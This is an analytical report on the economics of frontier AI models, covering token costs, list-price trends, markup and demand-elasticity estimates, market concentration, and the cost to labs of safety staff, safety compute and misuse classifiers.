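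Reasoning models use more tokens because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, use even more because they reread their previous work at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to an agent's record, the agent reads 110,000 tokens over ten steps and 1.64 million over forty, so a task with four times as many steps needs about 15 times as much reading.

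Labs soften this effect with caching: they store text the model has already processed and charge less when the model reuses it. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same headline price as Fable 5 but cut the price of reading cached text by 75 percent, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. In the forty-step example, 80,000 tokens are new and 1.56 million are cached, so the cut reduces the input bill from $2.36 to $1.19, ignoring the small surcharge for storing text.

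Fable 5.1 still cost more to use. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates each model's average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, a fixed set of tests.

| Model at maximum effort | Released in 2026 | List price, input/output | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10/$50 | $3.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $5/$25 | $2.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10/$50 | $3.76 |

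Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5. Artificial Analysis estimates that cheaper caching saved about $1.40 per task, so each task would otherwise have cost $5.16. In November, Anthropic cut every price by 20 percent with Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1. Yet the cost per task at maximum effort roughly doubled in independent tests, according to CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud spending. The model must therefore have used about two and a half times as many tokens.

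Measuring at maximum effort overstates the increase for many customers. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the index at that setting, at $3.76 per task, and 65 at the next setting down, at $2.72. New models can also be cheaper to use than their predecessors. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon performed slightly better than the model before it and cost about 17 percent less per task.

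No consistent series of task costs goes back to 2023, but the available figures suggest that costs have risen at the frontier. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index in late 2025 as $859 for GPT-5.1, $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5. By June 2026, the cost was $4,970 for Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Fable 5. Opus 4.5 and 4.8 had the same list price, so the difference in cost came from longer answers, more demanding tests or both. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index, and a later version gives Fable 5.1 a much lower score and a higher cost per task. *The Price of Progress* covers more models and finds that the cost of running frontier-level models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

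Models tend to need fewer tokens over time to reach the same level of ability. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) repeats an example from Epoch AI in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on a set of university-level math problems in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. Customers who want last year's results therefore pay less per token and use fewer tokens. Their spending rises when they take on harder work that costs more than they saved.

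### Du's study and the break in May 2024

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) looks for a trend in list prices and for when it changed. Du uses 62 hand-collected prices for models released between 2020 and 2026, the prices of 318 models on the online marketplace OpenRouter on March 28, 2026, and Epoch AI's database of 3,237 models. Du sorts models into tiers by input-token price and estimates how long prices in each tier take to halve.

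| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time to halve | Fall per year | Price variation explained by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold | 3% |

These declines are far slower than Epoch AI's because Du does not hold ability constant. An economy model released in 2026 is much better than one from 2023, and that improvement doesn't appear in the table.

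Sorting models by price also distorts the trends. If a lab replaces a $6 model with an equally good one at $4, the new model counts as mid-tier, so the flagship price does not fall. Du also applies the limits inconsistently, since the mid-tier series starts with GPT-3 at $60 and includes GPT-4 at $30, although the tier's upper limit is $5. The finding that flagship prices follow no steady trend is based on only 12 prices, but it agrees with the list prices above.

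To find a turning point, Du uses a Chow test, which compares one trend line through all the prices with separate lines before and after a chosen date. If S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines, the test statistic for Du's 60 usable prices is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / 56]

A large F means splitting the data gives a much better fit. Du tried many dates and got the highest F, 5.74, for May 1, 2024, with 16 prices before it and 44 after. Splitting the data there removes about 17 percent of the variation that the single line leaves unexplained.

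Du reports a probability of 0.5 percent that chance alone would produce such a result. That figure would be right if Du had chosen the date in advance. Trying many dates and keeping the best makes a high F more likely by chance, so statisticians require a higher value, usually about 5.9 for significance at the 5 percent level. Du's result falls just short. July 1, 2024 fits almost as well, with an F of 5.29, so the test does not identify the date very precisely.

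Du interprets the break as the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. That spring, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14. GPT-4o mini followed in July at $0.15. These releases, along with Du's finding that the market became less concentrated, make the interpretation plausible. But a Chow test can only detect that the trend changed, and it can't separate the effects of cheaper designs and cheaper competitors, which arrived together. The break may also partly reflect which models are in the data, since adding many small models would lower the average price even if no existing product became cheaper.

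The study's other calculations do not settle whether competition lowered prices. Du attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to better software and model design, which fits poorly with competition as the explanation. But Du measures productivity by comparing quality with price, so the calculation would count a lab's decision to accept a lower margin as technical progress. Better evidence would track an unchanged model's price and serving cost before and after a rival appeared.

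Du comes closer to this with reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55. Du argues that OpenAI's premium must have reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. The argument holds only if DeepSeek made a profit at that price and o1 was as cheap to run as R1. OpenAI's next large reasoning model, o3, came out at $10, a third less than o1 but still 18 times the price of R1.

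### What falling prices imply about margins

A lab can earn a higher percentage margin while its prices fall, if its costs fall by a larger percentage. For example, if a lab cuts its price from 10 to 2 while its marginal cost falls from 8 to 1, its margin rises from 20% to 50% of the price.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 2 |
| Marginal cost | 8 | 1 |
| Left per unit | 2 | 1 |
| Margin | 20% | 50% |

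The price fell by 80 percent and the cost by 87.5 percent, so the margin rose. If the cost had fallen only to 1.8, the margin would have dropped to 10 percent, but a chart of prices would look the same. Falling prices alone therefore do not prove that the labs' rents are falling.

The higher margin doesn't prove that rents are rising either. The lab now has 1 left from each unit instead of 2, so it must sell 100 units instead of 50 to cover a training bill of 100. Whether it has more money to spend on safety depends on how fast sales and training costs grow.

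OpenAI's compute margin and Anthropic's gross margin both rose after 2024, even as the price of a given level of model ability fell steeply.

Some price cuts probably reduced margins. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent and that of Terra, its mid-priced model, by 20 percent, and credited improvements in efficiency. It said that its engineering work had made its larger model, Sol, 20 percent cheaper to serve. If the same was true of Terra, the cut would have left Terra's margin unchanged. Luna's price fell from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. If its serving cost also fell by 20 percent, say from $0.60 to $0.48, its margin would have dropped from 90 to 60 percent. OpenAI could have kept the same margin only if Luna had become 80 percent cheaper to serve.

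### Price cuts and increases in 2026

OpenAI cut Luna's price three weeks after launching it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that labs often wait months before cutting prices, and that cheaper Chinese models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify theirs. Meta was also selling Muse Spark cheaply, at $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output. PitchBook thinks Meta can price it near or below cost because advertising funds the company.

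Anthropic responded within two weeks. It had planned to raise its mid-priced Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 in September but dropped the increase, according to The Stack. It gave no reason. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) links both labs' cheaper models to customers cutting back on AI spending or moving to Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

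On August 21, OpenAI cut the price of Sol, then its best model, from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the new price as promotional. PitchBook had written in July that it would conclude a price war had reached the top of the market if OpenAI or Anthropic cut a flagship's price by 15 percent or more before the end of August. The cut met that condition, but two weeks later OpenAI replaced Sol as its flagship with GPT-6 Astra, priced at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026).

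OpenAI kept cutting the prices of its models below Astra. When it announced the GPT-5.6 family in June, output from its most expensive model cost five times as much as output from its cheapest. On September 22, it released new versions of Sol and Luna at half the price of the models they replaced, according to Yotta Labs (2026). By late November, OpenAI charged $40 for output from GPT-6.2 Astra, 80 times the $0.50 price of GPT-6 Luna.

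In September, after a summer of deep price cuts on cheaper models, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still charging $10 and $50 for their best ones. The top price fell in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, below GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI then charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. The timing suggests that the two labs were responding mainly to each other.

Cheap rivals have pulled down the prices of small and mid-priced models but have had little visible effect on the top price. The top price was still higher in late November than at the start of the year, even though far cheaper alternatives were available. The Decoder reports that on one set of business tasks, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03 and scored 12 points lower.

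Customers may pay such a premium because mistakes are expensive. PitchBook compared Opus 4.8, at $0.60 per attempt, with Muse Spark, at about $0.13. It assumed that Opus succeeds 90 percent of the time and Muse Spark 75 percent, and that each failure wastes $17 of an employee's time. A finished task then costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark. Muse Spark would be cheaper if it succeeded more than about 88 percent of the time. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tested six models on difficult math questions and found that the more expensive reasoning models were worth using when a mistake cost more than one cent, if the customer didn't mind waiting. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to about $10 per mistake.

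The premium could shrink as other models become more reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is narrowing and the gap between American and Chinese models has almost disappeared. Some of the strongest competition comes from the labs' own cheaper models. Opus 5 cost half as much per token as Fable 5, and on long office tasks it did better work for 20 percent less, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

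This competition is clearer in the prices customers actually pay. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. American businesses on its platform paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, a fall of 41 percent. These averages are far below the top list prices, presumably because cached text and cheaper models account for most tokens. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the decline to price cuts and to customers choosing simpler models. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September.

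Only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models, so not many had left for the cheapest rivals. The threat that they might leave could still have influenced prices, and OpenAI's finance chief boasted that Luna cost less than some Chinese models. OpenAI's average price had fallen to $0.48 by September, while Anthropic's was $0.90. Anthropic could still charge more, but its customers could cut their bills by switching from Anthropic's Fable model to its Sonnet model.

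## Market studies: estimates of markups and pricing power

Anthropic's higher average price does not show how much profit the lab made on each token, or whether it could have charged more. Both depend on how many customers would leave if it raised its price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent.

### From elasticity to markup

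Suppose a firm sells one product and sets one price, P, to maximize its current profit. It sells Q units and each costs MC to serve. Before fixed costs such as training, its profit is

(P − MC) × Q

If the firm raises its price by a small amount ΔP, it gains ΔP on each unit it still sells. It also loses ΔQ sales, each of which earned P − MC. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss are equal:

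Q × ΔP = (P − MC) × ΔQ

Dividing both sides by P × ΔQ puts the Lerner index on the right. The left side becomes the percentage change in price divided by the percentage change in sales, which is one over the elasticity, ε. So

(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

A margin of 43 percent, the figure in OpenAI's 2025 accounts, would imply an elasticity of 1 / 0.43, or about 2.3. An elasticity of 4 implies a markup of 25 percent of the price. The invented lab, which charges 10 for a batch that costs 4 to serve, has an index of 0.6, so its price is most profitable if the elasticity is about 1.67. At that elasticity, raising the price by 1 percent would bring in an extra 0.1 on each of ten batches, or 1 in total, but the lab would lose sales of a sixth of a batch, on which it had earned a profit of 1.

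The rule gives an impossible answer when the elasticity is below 1, because the markup would have to exceed the price. A firm in that position should raise its price, since it would collect more revenue while serving fewer tokens.

Training costs don't appear in the formula, because the lab has already spent the money. Du found that among 18 models, those that cost 1 percent more to train sold for about 0.43 percent more per token. But models that cost more to train also tend to be larger and better, so this doesn't show that labs set prices to recover training costs.

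### When the rule fails

*Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, states that the rule assumes each firm sells a single product, maximizes its profit and is free to choose its price. Frontier labs sell many models, often price for growth and sometimes run out of chips, and each of these differences changes the formula.

| Situation | Most profitable Lerner index |
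|---|---|
| One product, one price, current profit only | 1/ε |
| Each unit sold today also brings later profit of F | 1/ε − F/P |
| Chips are fully used, and capacity for one more unit is worth K | 1/ε + K/P |
| A share D of lost buyers move to the lab's own other model, which earns m per unit | 1/ε + Dm/P |

For a lab with a serving cost of 4 and a demand elasticity of 2, the basic rule gives a price of 8 and an index of 0.5. If each sale also brings in 2 of later profit because new customers tend to stay, the most profitable price drops to 4. The index is then zero, even though customers are no more willing to leave than before.

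A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. Suppose customers leave easily, with an elasticity of 10, but the lab's chips are fully used and capacity for one more batch is worth 5. The most profitable price is 10 and the index is 0.6, the same as the invented lab's. Only 0.1 of that comes from customers' reluctance to leave, and the other 0.5 from the shortage.

A lab with several models can also charge more than the rule suggests, because some customers who leave one of its models switch to another. If the elasticity is 4, the price is 10, and 40 percent of lost customers switch to a model that earns the lab 5, the index is 0.45 instead of 0.25. Since these corrections work in different directions, nobody can infer a lab's elasticity from its margin without knowing the size of each correction.

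### What buyers do on OpenRouter

Most research on demand for AI models uses data from the OpenRouter marketplace, which sells access to hundreds of models through one API. A customer can switch models by changing one line of text. The marketplace publishes how many tokens each model handles, which the labs don't disclose. Its customers are mostly software developers and startups. The data exclude consumers using ChatGPT and big companies with negotiated contracts, so the results probably overstate how readily the labs' customers as a whole would leave.

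Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed three model releases between January and April 2025. Customers adopted the new models quickly, and use stabilized within weeks. Some releases mainly drew customers away from existing models, while others mainly added new demand. Many applications used several models at once. Fradkin did not estimate an elasticity.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to a full year and added data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's cloud. It plotted use of the leading models for 20 days before and after each of six releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other labs' models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained many users with no visible drop in use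 of other models. These comparisons have no control group, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and charge different prices for it. Using 32,539 daily observations, they compared hosts of the same model on the same day and adjusted for lasting differences between hosts. A 1 percent higher price was associated with 1.11 percent fewer tokens used.

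The elasticity of 1.11 measures competition between companies selling the same model, so we can't use it to estimate how many customers would leave Claude for ChatGPT. Some of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which sends requests to cheaper hosts when customers let it choose. Under the Lerner rule, an elasticity of 1.11 implies that hosts earn margins of 90 percent, which is implausible for a product that dozens of competitors can copy exactly. The most likely explanation is that the estimate captures only the first part of a slow response to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a shorter 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, does not list the elasticity among its main findings.

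Labs rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale, which makes demand for a single model hard to estimate. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), which uses weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026, therefore combines each provider's models into broader groups and estimates how customers switch between those groups.

### The most direct estimate

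*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, December 2026) is the most detailed study so far. It uses archived web pages to reconstruct weekly sales on OpenRouter for 41 developers from February 2024 to October 2026, and matches them with prices and benchmark scores. It uses these data to estimate how a model's share of use depends on its capability and price.

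The basic estimate of the price elasticity of demand for a typical model is about 0.7. The Lerner rule can't hold when elasticity is below 1, so either the labs were charging too little to maximize current profit or the estimate is too low. Zhang and colleagues suspect the estimate is too low, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability. Customers who pay for those advantages appear less sensitive to price than they are.

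To get around this, they needed a price change unrelated to quality. They tried the arrival of DeepSeek's cheap V3 and R1 models in January 2025, which suddenly made other models look expensive. But the same method gave similar answers for each of 26 eight-week periods, most of which had no comparable event, so it was only comparing expensive models with cheap ones.

They also looked at what happened after a lab changed the list price of an existing model. Customers respond slowly, with about half of the eventual change in a model's share arriving within five and a half weeks. After allowing for this delay, they estimated a price sensitivity of 0.87 (95 percent interval: 0.36 to 1.49), which is almost the same as the elasticity for a model with a small market share. Labs don't change prices at random, so this isn't an experiment either.

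Finally, Zhang and colleagues worked backwards from a margin of 73 percent, which they had estimated for developers of open-weight models. This gave a price sensitivity of 1.39 if developers price each model separately, and 1.87 if developers allow for customers moving between their own models. But this method assumes the Lerner rule, so its results can't also be evidence for the markup. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they have found a range for the price response but not a precise value.

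The difference matters for whether a lab could pay for safety by charging more. Suppose the invented lab, with its 60 percent margin, raises its prices by 5 percent. At an elasticity of 0.87, its gross profit rises by about 4 percent, which it could spend on safety every year. At an elasticity of 4, its gross profit falls by 11 percent. The published estimates are closer to the favorable case. But if they were right, labs could have earned more all along by raising prices, and competition has mostly pushed them to cut prices instead.

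Demand for AI as a whole responds less to price than demand for any one seller's AI, as Demirer and colleagues point out. A lab would therefore lose fewer customers if every lab raised its prices at once than if it raised its prices alone.

### Estimates based on cost

Another approach estimates marginal cost directly, without estimating demand. Open-weight models make this possible because outside hosts compete to sell them and need to cover only the cost of running them. If competition keeps the cheapest host's price close to that cost, the developer's markup is the difference between its own price and that host's price.

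Zhang and colleagues compared developers' prices with those of outside hosts for 43 models that had at least two such hosts. At the median, the developer charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host, which gives a margin of 73 percent. The middle half of the estimates ran from 20 to 83 percent. The median margin was 83 percent for Alibaba, 66 percent for Mistral, 19 percent for Moonshot, 10 percent for DeepSeek and zero for Cohere.

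A host's price can be a poor guide to the developer's cost. The host may run its chips less efficiently or add its own profit, which would make the developer's margin look too small. It may also sell at a loss to attract customers, or run a compressed or slower version of the model, which would make the margin look too large. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of the same model differed greatly in both speed and price.

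Outside companies can host closed models such as Claude only under a contract with the lab, which typically fixes the same price everywhere, so this method doesn't work for Anthropic or OpenAI. The closest substitute is to compare closed models with open ones of similar ability. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 87 percent cheaper at the same benchmark score, so a closed model sold for roughly 7.4 times as much. Assuming the open model sold at cost, the closed model's Lerner index would be 0.87 if both cost the same to run and 0.59 if the closed model cost three times as much. The labs don't disclose the size of their models, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

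DeepSeek disclosed its own serving costs in March 2025. Over 24 hours, it used an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia chips each. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, they cost $87,072. DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 if it had charged the full price of its R1 model for every token, which implies a margin of

(562,027 − 87,072) / 562,027 = 85%

DeepSeek said it had earned much less than this theoretical revenue because its website and app were free, its V3 model was cheaper than R1, and it gave discounts at night. If it had collected only a quarter of that revenue, its margin would have been 38 percent. That figure is a better guide to how much money the company had left, while the higher theoretical margin better reflects the markup on a token sold at full price. Neither margin accounts for the cost of research or training.

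The 85 percent also conflicts with the 10 percent that Zhang and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek from host prices. The two figures cover different periods and prices, but part of the gap is probably because DeepSeek could serve its own models more cheaply than other hosts. If so, estimates based on host prices would understate the margins of any developer that runs its models at unusually low cost.

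Engineers can also estimate cost from the speed of the hardware. DeepSeek reported that a server generated about 14,800 output tokens a second, or 53 million an hour. At $16 an hour for the server, a million output tokens cost $0.30 to produce. R1's price was $2.19, so the index was 0.86. For closed models, an outsider has to guess the size of the model, the type of chip and how many requests the lab processes together. If an analyst estimates that output selling for $40 costs $5 to produce, the estimated index is 0.88. If the analyst has guessed the model's size wrong and the true cost is $15, the actual index is 0.63.

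Nobody has published a credible Lerner index for OpenAI or Anthropic. Du includes a chart titled as one but does not report the values, cost data or method behind it. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's reported gross margin of 85 percent, but that uses average cost, while a Lerner index uses marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. In a quarter when Anthropic was renting extra chips at short notice, marginal cost could have been well above the average.

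### Concentration

Regulators often judge competition by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Du calculates that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent. Du had no sales volumes and estimated the shares from other information. Using a cutoff of 2,500, Du says the market moved from highly to moderately concentrated, but the market would still be highly concentrated under the 1,800 cutoff that US regulators adopted in 2023.

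MIT Sloan, the university's business school, calls high markups "all but inevitable" with so few sellers of closed models. There is a standard model in which concentration and markups do go together. If firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to supply, each firm's Lerner index equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand for the whole market. The average index, weighted by share, is then

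HHI / (10,000 × ε)

With an elasticity of 1, the fall that Du reports would have cut the average markup from 46 to 21 percent. But a price war could bring markups close to zero even in a market with two firms, and a small firm with a distinctive product could charge a high markup.

The labs' margins did not follow market concentration. OpenAI's compute margin doubled between January 2024 and October 2025, while Du's concentration index fell by about a third. Prices in different parts of the market also fit poorly with the theory that higher concentration leads to higher prices. Demirer and colleagues found that translation was the most concentrated use of AI on OpenRouter, with an index near 8,000, yet translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for people working on search engine rankings.

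Market shares also shift quickly. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point, and none of the ten most-used models in December had been on sale in February. The OECD similarly finds that labs have repeatedly overtaken one another and that prices have fallen, though it sees serious risks to competition elsewhere in the AI supply chain. A lab with a large share this quarter may therefore have little ability to raise its prices next quarter.

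### Quality, habit and scarce chips

The best evidence of pricing power is how much customers will pay for a better model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times as much use at the same price. To get as much use as the stronger model, the weaker one would have to cost about a quarter as much, even if customers were as price-sensitive as the highest estimates suggest. Programmers cared most about capability and people asking trivia questions cared least, so a lab that leads in coding can charge more for its lead in the most lucrative market.

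Customers' habits also give labs some pricing power. In Microsoft's data, about half of companies used more than one model by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier. But most of these companies still used a single model for over 90 percent of their work, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting with the others. Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed ones, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens reached about 45 percent in August 2025 before falling back to 25 percent by December. Either customers value something in closed models that benchmarks don't measure, or they distrust the alternatives.

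Part of the labs' markup may come from a shortage of chips. When every lab is short of computing power, none can take many customers from the others by cutting its price, so prices stay high even if customers have no loyalty. Who keeps the extra money depends on the lab's contract for computing power. If the invented lab has long-term capacity at 4 per batch while the market rate is 7, it keeps the difference of 3, but if it has to rent at the market rate, its supplier keeps it. Anthropic had both long-term and short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so it was in both positions.

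Unlike a markup based on quality, this kind should shrink as chips become plentiful. Reports in December of unsold Nvidia servers suggest that this may soon be testable. The price of the best models had already fallen by 20 percent in November, but Anthropic and OpenAI were also competing with each other, so the cut doesn't show which explanation is right.

Labs have less power over customers who can easily leave. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) quotes advice that companies use several AI tools, or at least stay flexible, because the market is too unsettled to commit to one supplier. It is less clear how often customers take such advice. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, drawing on work by Fradkin and others, reports that new models rarely take users from rival labs. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its revenue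 share within 12 weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses in a year.

These findings can be reconciled. Demirer and colleagues followed each release for only 20 days, while Zhang and colleagues followed models for a year. A customer can also keep its existing work on Claude and give new work to Gemini, which lowers Claude's share without reducing its sales. The typical leading model that was still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less in dollars than at the start, because spending on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold. But models lost over 5 percent of their share a week within individual applications, so customers do eventually move their work.

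They usually do so while the old model's price stays the same. Closed models changed price in fewer than 5 percent of months in the same data. A lab can therefore keep a high percentage markup on a model long after most new business has gone elsewhere, but that markup will pay for little safety work.

A lab's position lasts longer than any one model because the lab uses what it has learned to build the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rivals close about 40 to 50 percent of a developer's lead in a year. That leaves some room for a short delay, provided the lab keeps improving its models in the meantime.

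A lab that stopped releasing models altogether would have much less leeway. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a developer with 27 percent of the market would lose nearly two thirds of its share in six months if its rivals kept improving. If every closed-model developer stopped together, each would lose about 23 percent of its share in that time, all of it to open-weight models and other alternatives. These rates apply to OpenRouter's customers, who switch models unusually readily. Companies that have built a model into their systems would take longer to leave, though Zhang and colleagues expect the heaviest users to move quickly because they recover the cost of switching within weeks.

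## Cost estimates: safety staff, research compute and safeguards

Spending more on safety while continuing to release models costs a lab much less than losing most of its market share. Outsiders don't know how much labs already spend, because no frontier lab is known to publish an annual safety budget and the usual cost categories don't list it separately. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025 and another $2.9 billion on staff and other expenses. The computing figure includes safety experiments and the filters that check customers' requests, while safety researchers' pay is part of the staff figure.

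### Safety staff

The labs don't regularly publish the size of their safety teams either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the long-term safety of advanced AI, and that only about 16 were left. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety across labs, nonprofits and universities.

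If each of those 600 people cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $300 million a year. Top researchers at frontier labs can cost far more, but even 200 of them at $2 million a year each would cost Anthropic $100 million a quarter, less than 1 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A lab that wanted to double its safety staff would probably find it harder to recruit experienced people than to pay them.

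Independent ratings don't show how much labs spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the highest grade in its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades depend largely on published policies, test results and survey answers, so a lab could raise its grade at little cost by disclosing more, and doubling its research budget could have almost no effect.

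### The share of computing power

The evidence on computing is somewhat better. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company divided its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose this measure partly because outsiders can verify computing more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

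The snapshot covers one week in July. Press reports on it give two figures for safety, 6 percent and 12 percent, and differ on what the larger one covers. At Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate, these come to about $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion if both are shares of all computing, and less if they are shares of research computing only.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that the share does not measure the whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher examining a small model for signs of deception may need few chips but a lot of time.

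Safety's share of compute spending can also fall while the amount spent on safety rises steeply. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If safety's share had fallen from 12 to 6 percent over that time, spending on safety compute would still have risen from about $50 million to $2.4 billion a year.

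People also disagree about which work counts as safety. Researchers who wanted AI systems to do what people intend helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique also turned raw language models into products such as ChatGPT, so a lab could fairly count spending on it as safety research or as product development.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. In its hypothetical example, a lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for filters that detect misuse. The lab could report that safety takes 4 percent of its compute, or 8 percent with the filters. If an eighth of its capability research also improved safety, it could count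 that too and report 16 percent.

The rule is strict because Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that governments or labs could use to limit AI progress. A company under such a limit would be tempted to relabel its capability work as safety, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability work than leave a loophole. They accept that the boundary between the two is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. Their approach will tend to understate what a lab spends on safety, while a company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to overstate it.

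### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

OpenAI made the best-known commitment of computing power to safety, but it was hard to measure. In July 2023, the company set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

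The promise was smaller than it sounded. OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, according to You's analysis. Suppose a lab can do 100 units of computing in the first year and triples that every year. Over four years it does 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. Reserving a fifth of the original capacity for all four years would provide 80 units, or 2 percent of the total, whereas 20 percent of all computing would be 800 units.

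OpenAI lost a lot of money in those years, but the reports describe a dispute over chips, which every team wanted. A richer company might have had the same dispute.

### The running cost of safeguards

Labs have published more precise figures for safeguards that run while a model is in use. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports how much computing power an early version required, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor that needs much less.

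| System | Added inference cost | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% more than without it |
| January 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% |

The effect on profit depends on the gross margin. A lab that spends 15 percent of its revenue on inference would lose 3.6 percentage points of margin with the older system and 0.15 points with the newer one. The invented lab, which spends 40 percent, would lose 9.5 and 0.4 points.

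Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap test looks at every exchange, using signals the main model has already computed, and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the cheap test adds a fraction c₁ to inference costs, the expensive one adds c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges go to the second stage, the total is

c₁ + f × c₂

With c₁ at 0.3 percent, c₂ at 25 percent and f at 3 percent, the added cost is 1.05 percent. If the expensive classifier checked everything, it would be 25 percent.

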